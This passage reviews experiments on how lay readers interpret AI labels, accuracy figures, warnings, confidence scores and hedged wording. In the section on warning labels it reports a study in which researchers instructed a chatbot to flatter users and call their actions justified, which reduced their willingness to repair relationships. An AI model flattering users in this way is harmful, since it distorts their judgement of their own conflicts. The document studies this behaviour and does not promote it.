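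People liked the labels. One compared using them to shopping for a washing machine, and another said that the label let him decide immediately. Quick decisions help only if people read the labels correctly, and many didn't. Robustness on these labels meant how well a program copes with images altered to fool it. One person thought it meant that the model rarely hallucinates, but hallucination is when a language model makes things up. Several couldn't work out how the overall score weighed accuracy against power consumption. The colours showed how each program compared with others, and one person asked what green meant for him. Some didn't notice that the small icons were coloured until they saw a second label.

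The 16 people interviewed had more experience with AI than most of the public. Eleven had trained machine-learning models, and only one had no practical experience with AI. Fischer and colleagues didn't give them a comprehension test, so the interviews can't show how common each mistake is. But if people with this much experience misread the label, shoppers are unlikely to do better without an explanation.

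The interviews also suggest that a label can change what people care about. When participants talked about their work in general, they mostly wanted AI systems to perform well. After seeing the labels, they mentioned energy consumption as often as accuracy. Fischer and colleagues see this as a useful nudge towards sustainability. The effect also gives label designers considerable influence, because people may not consider a property that the label omits.

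Lay people respond strongly to coloured labels even when they don't know how those colours were chosen. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of fictional smart fridges and voice assistants. Some of the products had a traffic-light label for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness, and a computer assigned the colours at random. Pfeuffer told participants that the label reflected seven criteria from the European Commission and briefly described them, but deliberately didn't explain how much a product had to do to earn a green light or how the criteria were combined into one grade.

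People trusted products with better grades more, had stronger intentions to use them, and were willing to pay more for them. Advertising slogans made no difference. People who knew more about AI reacted more strongly to the grades, trusting products with green grades more and those with red grades less.

Pfeuffer concludes that the labels effectively communicated differences in trustworthiness. Participants did understand which grade was better, but the products had no real differences, so the experiment can't show whether a label brings trust closer to what a product deserves. It does show that people will act on a grade without knowing the rule behind it, so a careless or dishonest grader could mislead them.

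### Choosing between good and bad systems

Testing whether a label improves decisions requires AI systems that differ in quality. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, set up a simulated market with 330 participants. Each made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews, and earned money for each correct decision. They could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. After each decision, they learned whether it was right and saw a new set of ten systems.

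One group saw only the systems' names, while another saw an accuracy label for each system. Like a real benchmark result, the label was informative but incomplete. Every system with a low figure was bad, but a third of the bad systems had a high figure because they did well on tests and poorly on new cases.

| Bad systems among the ten | Bad choices without labels | Bad choices with accuracy labels |
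|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% |

The last two columns show how often people who chose to use a system picked a bad one. The labels helped a great deal when bad systems were rare but very little when they were common. People with labels also got about 1.2 more decisions right out of ten when there were three bad systems, and about 0.8 more when there were six. With nine, the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

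Much of this pattern arose because the label left out necessary information, so even a perfect reader couldn't have avoided most of the errors. When six systems were bad, four of them had low figures. A person who avoided those four and chose at random among the other six would still pick a bad system a third of the time, which is close to what participants did. When nine systems were bad, the same person would pick a bad one three times out of four. Participants did somewhat worse than that, and Erlei and colleagues suggest that the mental effort of dealing with so many ambiguous labels may be one reason.

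Labels changed which systems people chose, but not how often they used one. When nearly all the systems were bad, many people kept delegating even though they would have done better deciding for themselves. Another group of 30 people saw both accuracy and data quality, which together identified the one good system among the ten. They rarely picked a bad system, but they delegated only 58 percent of their decisions, even though the good system was right 90 percent of the time. As a result, they earned about 20 percent less than they could have.

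Erlei and colleagues discuss overconfidence and a wish to stay in control as possible reasons why these people found the right system but used it too little. This experiment gives the clearest evidence that a summary label can improve decisions. Unlike in real markets, however, every system displayed the same figure for the same task, and nobody could exaggerate it.

### What drug facts boxes have that AI cards lack

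Medicine has a better-tested summary for lay readers. In the 2000s the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin developed the drug facts box, a one-page table that compares people who took a drug with people who took a placebo or another drug. For each benefit and side effect, it gives the share of each group that experienced it.

In 2009 Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published two randomised trials with American adults. Everyone received real advertisements for two drugs, but for one group a drug facts box replaced the small print. In the trial on heartburn drugs, one drug was clearly the better choice. Among people with the box, 68 percent chose this more effective drug, compared with 31 percent of those with the small print. In the other trial, 72 percent of people with the box correctly stated how much a cholesterol drug reduced the risk of what it was meant to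 prevent, compared with 9 percent of the others.

The box's clear layout helped, but so did the data in it. Clinical trials measure outcomes that patients care about, such as heart attacks, and include a comparison group, so readers can see how much difference the drug makes without knowing pharmacology. An accuracy of 91.3 percent doesn't show how many mistakes people would make without the model, or what happens to anyone when the model is wrong.

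Researchers could produce something similar for an AI system with a single purpose. A box for a skin checker might show how many melanomas doctors found among 1,000 patients with the software and without it, and how many healthy people had an unnecessary biopsy in each group. This would require a trial with patients, which costs far more than running the software on stored images. The wording would matter too, because Bogucka and colleagues cite evidence that people who struggle with numbers understand counts such as "3 out of 10" more easily than percentages.

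A general chatbot is harder to summarise because people use it for homework, legal letters and medical worries, and no single group of users or outcome represents all these uses. Developers have plenty of benchmark results and can choose which to publish. TechTarget's *model card in machine learning* points out that labels work best when people can compare similar products, and that model cards, unlike food labels, have no standard that makes this possible. Separate summary boxes for common uses might be more practical than one box for the whole chatbot.

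Privacy labels are closer to model cards, because they mostly describe what a company does and contain few measured outcomes. In 2010 Patrick Kelley and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested standardised privacy notices, including a table modelled on nutrition labels, with 764 people. People found information more accurately and quickly in the standardised notices than in ordinary privacy policies. This is good evidence for a fixed format, although finding a fact is easier than deciding whether to share your data.

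Apple later introduced privacy labels in its App Store, which app developers fill in themselves. Researchers who interviewed 24 iPhone users found that unfamiliar terms and a confusing structure led to misunderstandings of the labels. Erlei and colleagues add that such labels often fail because companies report selectively or because the labels take too much effort to understand. A better layout can reduce that effort, but readers still can't tell from a label whether the company filled it in honestly.

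## Accuracy claims, stated limits and warnings

People who never open a model card may still see one sentence about an AI system, in an advertisement or under a chat window. That sentence usually gives the system's accuracy on a set of test cases, a limit (a kind of case the system handles badly, such as photographs of woodpeckers) or a warning that doesn't specify the kind of case, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes".

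Someone who knows that a bird-identification app confuses woodpeckers can double-check its woodpecker identifications and accept the ones for sparrows. A general warning may prompt people to check the app's answers, but it doesn't show which ones are likely to be wrong. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show this either, and it is easy to misread.

### What 95 percent accuracy means for a positive result

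Suppose 1,000 people take a screening test for a disease that 1 percent of them have, and an AI system reads the results. It flags 95 percent of the people who are ill (its sensitivity, which is the hit rate in signal detection theory, not d') and clears 95 percent of those who are healthy (its specificity). The system's developer can truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy.

Of the 1,000 people, 10 are ill, and the system flags nearly all of them. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 990 healthy people, or about 50. So about 60 people get a positive result, and only about 10 of them, roughly one in six, have the disease.

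Bayes's rule gives the same answer in probabilities:

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.16

The answer depends heavily on how common the disease is:

| Share of the 1,000 who are ill | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 95% |

The system performs equally well in every row. A developer who tests it on equal numbers of ill and healthy people will find that 95 percent of its alarms are right, and a hospital clinic that sees mostly people with symptoms may find something similar. Results from a phone app that anyone can use will be closer to the top row. Negative results are much more reassuring there, because on average fewer than one of the roughly 941 people the system clears is ill. Accuracy alone can also make a useless system look good. If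 1 percent of people are ill, a program that cleared everybody would be 99 percent accurate.

Counts like "10 of the 60 people flagged" are natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) argued in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* that nobody can judge whether people are capable of Bayesian reasoning without specifying the format of the information. They later gave physicians a problem about mammography, where the correct answer was about 7.5 percent. Only 8 percent of the physicians came close when the information was in probabilities, compared with 46 percent when it was in frequencies (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1999). In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students working on four problems were correct 7 percent of the time with probabilities and 45 percent with natural frequencies.

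Other groups do worse. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 4 percent of people answered correctly with probabilities and 24 percent with frequencies. In the paper's own experiment, many people who received frequencies turned them back into probabilities and got stuck. The advantage also varies with the audience. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports a trial with 329 students in which 36.2 percent found the right answer with frequencies and 21.6 percent with a format based on odds, but the psychology students among them showed no clear difference. Since most people can't work out the answer even with frequencies, a developer who wants them to know the chance that an alarm is right should print it, along with the population it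 applies to.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Seeing an accuracy figure can increase people's trust in a program even when the figure should reduce it. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports an experiment on spotting deception in which people trusted a program's predictions more when they saw a claimed accuracy of only 50 percent than when they saw no figure. Explaining the 50 percent as a frequency removed almost all of this effect. So some of the extra trust probably came from seeing a number at all, rather than from its value.

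In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that familiar analogies made a stated accuracy easier to understand but didn't necessarily improve how people relied on the system.

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports the best-known experiments on accuracy claims. In the largest, 1,994 people read about 40 speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Some people saw no accuracy figure, and others learned that the model had been right on 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of earlier cases. Each figure was true of a different model, but Yin and colleagues chose dates on which all four models made the same predictions, so any difference in how often people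 followed the model came from the figure.

People followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was 90 or 95 percent than when it was 60 or 70 percent or not given. Stated accuracy explained about 6 percent of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it. Halfway through the study, everyone learned how many of their own predictions had been right and that the model had scored 80 percent. After that, stated accuracy explained only 1.4 percent of the variation. Trust ratings followed the same pattern, and paying people for correct predictions made no detectable difference.

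Learning how a model has performed weakens the effect of its stated accuracy but doesn't always remove it. In a second experiment, with 757 people, the stated accuracy was 60 or 90 percent. This figure still influenced people when they then learned that the model had been right on all of the first 20 dates, but it had no detectable effect when they learned that the model had been right on only 55 percent of them. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used stated figures of 50 and 90 percent, and the effect persisted even at 55 percent.

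This behaviour is mostly sensible. People with no other evidence should rely more on a model that did well on earlier cases, and they should revise that view when they see it perform. But these results are rates of agreement, so they can't show whether people got better at telling good advice from bad. Accuracy labels are better suited to choosing between systems, as in Erlei and colleagues' simulated market.

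Outside an experiment, people may never be told how often the model was right. Someone who gets a reassuring score from a mole-checking app may not find out for years whether the score was correct.

### Telling people about limits

Ventura and colleagues tested whether an introduction could do some of this work in advance. Their 418 British participants saw 15 skin images, each with the panel of scores and heat map described at the start of the report. Everyone first learned a standard rule for recognising suspicious moles and read about the system's overall accuracy in everyday terms. The rest of the introduction took one of five forms:

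- no example predictions
- two examples in which the system was confident
- two examples in which it was unsure
- one example of each
- one example of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can greatly change the prediction even though the mole is the same

For every image, participants used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, rate its trustworthiness and estimate its accuracy. Ventura and colleagues then measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and the system's actual performance, using six benchmarks.

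Surprisingly, the demonstration of limits increased trust. People who saw it gave the predictions an average trust rating of about 73, compared with 67 among those who saw no examples, and their estimates of accuracy were about 6 points higher. They also scored higher on a check of whether they had understood the system's limits, so they had noticed the message. Perhaps a system seems better tested when its makers openly discuss its faults, but the experiment wasn't designed to find out.

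The comparison also can't separate the effect of examples from the effect of limits, because one group saw both and the other saw neither. A cleaner comparison is between the limits group and the group that saw one example of each kind, whose introduction differed only in leaving out the demonstration. The latter group's ratings were slightly lower, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

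Ventura and colleagues conclude that only disclosing limits reliably affected calibration, and only in the ratings of individual cases. The group that saw the limits differed from the group with no examples on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy. The article doesn't state which group was closer to the truth, so this is evidence that disclosure changed calibration, but not that it improved it. On a general trust questionnaire at the end, the differences between the groups disappeared once the analysis adjusted for how trusting people had been beforehand.

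Participants saw one of five sets of images, and the set seemed to matter much more than the introduction they had read. It explained 31 to 33 percent of the variation in calibration for individual cases, compared with about 3 percent for the introduction. Some of this gap comes from how calibration is calculated. If everybody rates every prediction at 70, people whose set contains 70 percent correct predictions will look perfectly calibrated, and people whose set contains 90 percent will be off by 20 points, even though the images did not affect anyone's ratings. In the ratings themselves, the two influences were similar, with the set of images explaining 6 to 7 percent of the variation and the introduction about 5 percent.

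Experience over the 15 cases didn't noticeably improve calibration either. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, but this change was no longer significant once the analysis included the introductions, and the statistical models meant to track calibration over time didn't produce usable results. Participants never found out which predictions were right. This may explain the lack of improvement better than an inability to learn, since people in the speed-dating experiments adjusted after receiving their own score and the model's.

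Participants in the skin experiment didn't have to accept or reject anything, so it can't show how a stated limit affects decisions. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, placing each limit beside the predictions it concerned. They asked 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some had an AI system they believed was 90 percent accurate, and some had the same system with notes, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", on the kinds of items it often got wrong.

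People with the notes were more accurate than people working alone, by about 14 percentage points on the reviews and 8 on the birds. They didn't do significantly better overall than people who had the AI without the notes, though with 25 people in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The notes made no difference to overall accuracy on the satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90 percent of the time.

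Telling people about a specific limit of an AI can help, as it did when they identified woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's suggestions were less accurate than people with no AI, because they accepted its mistakes. People who also saw the notes on its limits did as well as those working alone. The notes for fake reviews didn't produce this benefit. People knew that the AI was unreliable on short reviews, but they were poor at spotting fakes themselves and had no better way to judge.

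Although the notes changed what people did with the woodpeckers, ratings of trust and helpfulness were about the same with and without them.

### A warning that changed opinions more than decisions

The reverse pattern appeared in an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. In earlier experiments, such a chatbot had made people less willing to repair their relationships.

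One group saw no label. Another saw a banner throughout the chat that identified the chatbot as AI, not human. A third saw a banner that warned, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. Participants then rated the chatbot, how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise or otherwise make amends.

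The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. This finding is relevant to bills in California and New York that have proposed warning labels for companion chatbots. The table shows the effects of the two explicit warnings as Cohen's d, the difference from the unlabelled group in standard deviations (a different measure from d').

| What people rated | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
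|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | -0.18 | -0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | -0.11 | -0.11 |
| Its objectivity | -0.11 | -0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | -0.15 | -0.11 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | -0.08 (not significant) | -0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | -0.01 (not significant) |

Even the largest of these effects (d = -0.18) is small. If one person who saw the warning and one who didn't were picked at random, the one who saw it would trust the chatbot less about 55 percent of the time.

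Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence. They suggest that the influence may come from feeling understood and cared for, which the warnings didn't change. People may also think that flattery works on others but not on them, or become less careful because they feel the warning has taught them how the system works.

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title implies. The effect on trust in the chatbot's performance (-0.11) was significant and the effect on people's belief that they were right (-0.09) was not, but the two are almost the same size. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect of interest. For the two explicit warnings, the results rule out a benefit of that size in only one case, the effect of the longer warning on the intention to make amends. The study did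 not track what participants did afterwards, so even the measures of influence record only what people said they should do.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, go beyond the distinction between trust and reliance by separating three responses to an answer: being sceptical of it, checking it and relying on it. Their review found that nearly all studies measure reliance, while few measure scepticism or checking directly. They cite one experiment in which countermeasures made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

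Warning medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no detectable effect on their decisions in a trial with 186 participants. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave them three cases that fitted two diagnoses equally well. After each student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3 percent of the time without the warning and 15.9 percent with it. Because so few switched even without the warning, it had little room to reduce switching. The estimate is also imprecise, and is compatible with anything from roughly halving the odds of switching to multiplying them by two and a half. Because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, the trial couldn't show whether a warning helps people reject bad advice.

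### The case for warnings

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) found a benefit from a warning in an experiment where advice could be right or wrong. The 400 participants answered difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test, received advice from a language model, and could then answer again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem.

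When the advice was wrong and contradicted their first answer, people who saw the reminder rejected it 56 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent of the time for those who saw the advice alone. They followed correct advice 71 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Their d', a measure of how well they distinguished correct advice from wrong advice, was about 0.7, compared with 0.3. So the reminder seems to have done more than make people generally suspicious. It probably prompted some of them to reread the question, which can help with a logic puzzle but was of little use with the ambiguous diagnoses.

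This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it. Each person answered only two logic questions, and the improvement in the main measure of appropriate reliance was barely significant (p = 0.04) in a study that tested several designs. The reminder produced no such improvement when the same people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. However, Bo and colleagues cite a classroom study in which a similar notice reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance.

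Warnings could also have effects too small for these experiments to detect. Ibrahim and colleagues had about 650 people in each group, but they would have needed about 1,900 per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. An effect that size would barely matter to one person, but it could still matter overall because a banner costs almost nothing and can appear in millions of conversations.

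Warnings may also affect people after the first session. People who saw the explicit warnings said they were less likely to use the sycophantic chatbot again. If they followed through, they would receive less flattery over the following months, even though the warning did little to protect them during the first chat. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, the researcher Pat Pataranutaporn told the journalist O'Donnell that he expects people to worry less about false advice and use chatbots more when companies remove medical disclaimers.

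Warnings could also become less effective over time. Bo and colleagues point out that people learn to ignore an alarm that is always on, and suggest showing the reminder only when errors are especially likely. The reminder would then be more like the notes about woodpeckers, because seeing it would give people information about the answer in front of them. Blanchard and colleagues likewise consider specific information about where a system fails more promising than general warnings, though they stress that there is little evidence so far.

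Organisations also post warnings to reduce their legal liability, but Blanchard and colleagues think this protection is limited. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer received misleading information from the airline's chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

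## Confidence scores and expressions of doubt

A confidence score could help people decide which answers to check because, unlike a fixed warning under a chat window, it changes from one answer to the next. This works only if scores are lower for answers that are more likely to be wrong, and if readers know what the score refers to.

### What a score of 80 percent means

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. Among all the answers marked 80 percent, about 80 percent are correct, and the same holds for every other value. (Lee and See used "calibration" for people's trust. Here it describes the score itself.)

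Many confidence scores don't match how often the predictions are correct. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather model that predicts a 90 percent chance of rain on a set of days, only 70 percent of which turn out wet. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident in this way. Developers can often correct the problem by comparing past scores with outcomes. If predictions marked 90 percent have come true 70 percent of the time, the program can display 70 percent instead.

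Expected calibration error is a common measure of how closely confidence scores match accuracy. Researchers group answers with similar scores, find the gap between each group's average score and its share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its number of answers. Suppose an AI gives 60 answers a score of 90 percent and gets 42 of them (70 percent) right, and gives another 40 answers a score of 60 percent and gets 24 (60 percent) right. The gaps are 20 points and 0 points, so the error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 points.

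A calibrated score can still be useless for finding mistakes. An AI that is right three times in four could attach "75 percent" to every answer and have zero calibration error, but its right and wrong answers would all have the same score. A useful score also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

A confidence score also differs from the probability of the event in question. If the chance of rain is 30 percent, a model that predicts a dry day is 70 percent confident. Nizri and colleagues point out that a couple planning an outdoor wedding may still book a hall because a 30 percent risk is too high for them. Other numbers look like confidence scores but measure something else. The skin checker's reliability score, for instance, measures how familiar a photograph is. Language models calculate a probability for each word they produce, which can be low simply because several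 words would do equally well.

### Which cases a percentage refers to

Even a calibrated percentage can mislead people who don't know what it is a percentage of. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a 2002 survey of 750 people in five cities about what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that it will rain on 3 out of 10 days with conditions like tomorrow's. Participants could choose this reading or one of two wrong ones, that it will rain for 30 percent of the time or in 30 percent of the region.

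About two-thirds of participants in New York chose the correct meaning of "a 30 percent chance of rain". In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, only between a fifth and a third did, and the most common choice was that it would rain 30 percent of the time. When participants explained the forecast in their own words, several in New York and Berlin thought it meant that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain.

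Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the confusion to a missing reference class, the set of cases that a percentage refers to. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30 to 50 percent chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30 to 50 percent of their own sexual encounters.

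People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the right reading (the correlation was 0.2). Official explanations sometimes contributed to the confusion. The Dutch weather service's website paired a 30 to 70 percent chance of rain with the words "in some places", which suggests that the number refers to area.

The misreadings made little difference to what people said they would do. For an hour's errand on foot, those who chose the right reading said they would take an umbrella once the chance of rain reached 56 percent on average, compared with 54 percent for those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51 percent for those who thought it referred to area. People have plenty of experience with forecasts and the weather that follows, so they may know roughly how to act on the number without being able to define it. Few have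 similar experience with an AI's confidence scores.

A reader who sees a score of 80 percent beside a long chatbot answer might make the same kind of mistake and think that four-fifths of the sentences are true. Stating the reference class would help prevent this. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy did so in an early experiment on AI confidence, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), by telling people how many times out of 10 the model was right about "individuals similar to this one".

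### When a good score doesn't improve decisions

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It gives 50 of its answers a confidence score of 90 percent and the other 50 a score of 60 percent, and both scores are calibrated. Ana and Ben would each get 70 of the questions right on their own. Ana does equally well on both sets of questions, but Ben struggles with the same questions as the AI.

| Who decides | Right on the 50 marked 90% | Right on the 50 marked 60% | Total right |
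|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Ana alone | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Ana, following only the answers marked 90% | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Ben alone | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Ben, following only the answers marked 90% | 45 | 28 | 73 |

Ana should accept the AI's answer when its confidence score is 90 percent and overrule it when the score is 60 percent, which makes her more accurate than either she or the AI would be alone. The AI is more accurate than Ben at both scores, so he has no reason to treat the two groups of answers differently, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated. If he overruled the 60 percent answers as Ana does, he would get two fewer right than if he accepted everything.

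Zhang and colleagues asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts such as age and occupation. After each guess, the workers chose between their own prediction and the AI's. Half of the workers saw calibrated confidence scores. On these cases, workers alone were right 65 percent of the time and the AI was right 75 percent of the time.

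People who saw confidence scores chose the AI's prediction much more often when its confidence was above 80 percent, while people who saw no scores chose it about equally often at every confidence level. This is what a score should do, and it happened even among people who had to decide whether to delegate without seeing the AI's prediction. But final decisions were not significantly more accurate. People also found the cases where the AI was unsure hard, and they were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level. When the AI was very confident, people had usually reached the same answer already, so there was little to correct.

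The experiment had only nine people in each of its eight conditions, so it could have missed a modest improvement. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites other work, by Bansal and colleagues, in which numerical confidence scores improved people's performance at answering questions and judging the sentiment of a text.

When people consult several AI systems, an answer that one system gives with 90 percent confidence may also be less likely to be correct than an answer that another gives with 80 percent. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who formed teams with AI systems built by different developers. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine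 in the periodic table, one system answered carbon with 93 percent confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87 percent. The players had already said nitrogen and kept that answer.

Teams gave the confidence scores as their reason in only 2.2 percent of the decisions analysed. Those decisions were right 52.3 percent of the time, though that figure rests on few cases. Teams were far more likely to go by whether the two systems agreed. The players may have learned that the scores were a poor guide. In another part of the game, one AI interrupted a question with "Willy Wonka" at 90 percent confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately silenced it for the rest of the match.

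### What readers can tell from a chatbot's wording

Chatbots don't usually display a confidence score, so readers have to judge from the text how sure the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the model's confidence or doubt readers fail to pick up. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Participants saw only the question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The questions were multiple-choice, covered subjects such as physics and history, and were too hard for most participants to answer alone.

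People consistently overestimated how often the models were right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table reports this ability as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
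|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had useful information about their own errors that their explanations didn't convey. These models are now old, and the gap may differ in current ones.

In a second experiment, 179 people read answers that the model had worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none. People had more confidence in answers with surer wording. They also had more confidence in longer answers, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

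Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. They kept only the cases in which low confidence happened to come with uncertain wording, or high confidence with certain wording. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy, and people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Because this was a simulation, participants never used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so they had no chance to learn that its expressions of doubt were informative, or to start ignoring them.

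Matched wording also didn't improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. They could recognise doubtful answers, but when they chose a different one, they were right only 33 percent of the time, while the model's answer would have been right in 39 percent of those cases.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

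An AI's expressions of doubt should be more useful to people who can look things up. Kim and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and let them use any source. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight right. For two of these groups, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in impersonal terms ("It's not clear, but...").

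| Group | Final answer agreed with the AI's | Final answer was right | Intention to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | n/a |

First-person doubt ("I'm not sure") significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy compared with no expressed doubt. The changes with impersonal doubt ("It's not clear") were smaller and could have been due to chance. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of doubt, so the results don't establish that first-person wording improves accuracy more than impersonal wording.

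Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the phrases couldn't show readers which answers were wrong. The phrases seem to have worked by making people check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34 percent of the answers that expressed doubt and 23 percent of the others. But they were about equally accurate on both kinds (76 and 74 percent), so seeing doubt in some answers may have made them more careful with all of them. People with no AI did at least as well, as might be expected when the AI was wrong half the time.

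Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, followed this up with 192 people and similar medical questions, again with an AI that was right half the time. They replaced the phrases with uncertainty scores from the model. One group saw a score for the whole answer, another a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw individual words shaded darker red the less sure the model was of them. A fourth group saw no scores.

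None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading individual words was meant to draw attention to weak points, but it made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for the whole answer or for each step made people less confident in their own answers without increasing agreement with the AI. People who saw scores for each step also checked less elsewhere, perhaps because examining the steps felt like checking.

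This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the experiments differed in more than the use of numbers. Language models often give wrong answers high confidence scores, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept such scores to reflect real systems, so participants could see a wrong answer with little sign of doubt. The researchers also based the shading on word probabilities but got the scores for the other two displays by asking the model how sure it was. So the experiment can't establish that more detail, by itself, makes people agree more.

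### Learning to read a skewed score

People who use the same AI repeatedly might learn to correct for a misleading score. Li and Steyvers tested this in *Learning to Trust* (2026) with 200 people over 50 rounds. In each round, coloured dots moved on a screen for a second, and an AI named the most common colour and gave a confidence score. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. The colours were equally common, so the score was the only useful clue.

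The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the task. In the standard version, a confidence score above 50 percent usually meant that the AI was right. The cutoff was 75 percent for the overconfident AI, whose scores were too high, and 25 percent for the underconfident AI. In the reversed version, a high score usually meant that the AI was wrong. Someone who knew the pattern could tell right answers from wrong ones 97 percent of the time.

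| Type of score | Correct judgments in rounds 1 to 10 | Correct judgments in rounds 41 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to read the overconfident and underconfident scores as well as the standard ones in a session of about nine minutes. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers at first but only 19 percent by the end. With the standard AI, the rates at which people accepted right and wrong answers correspond to a d' (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of about 0.6 at the start and 2.2 at the end.

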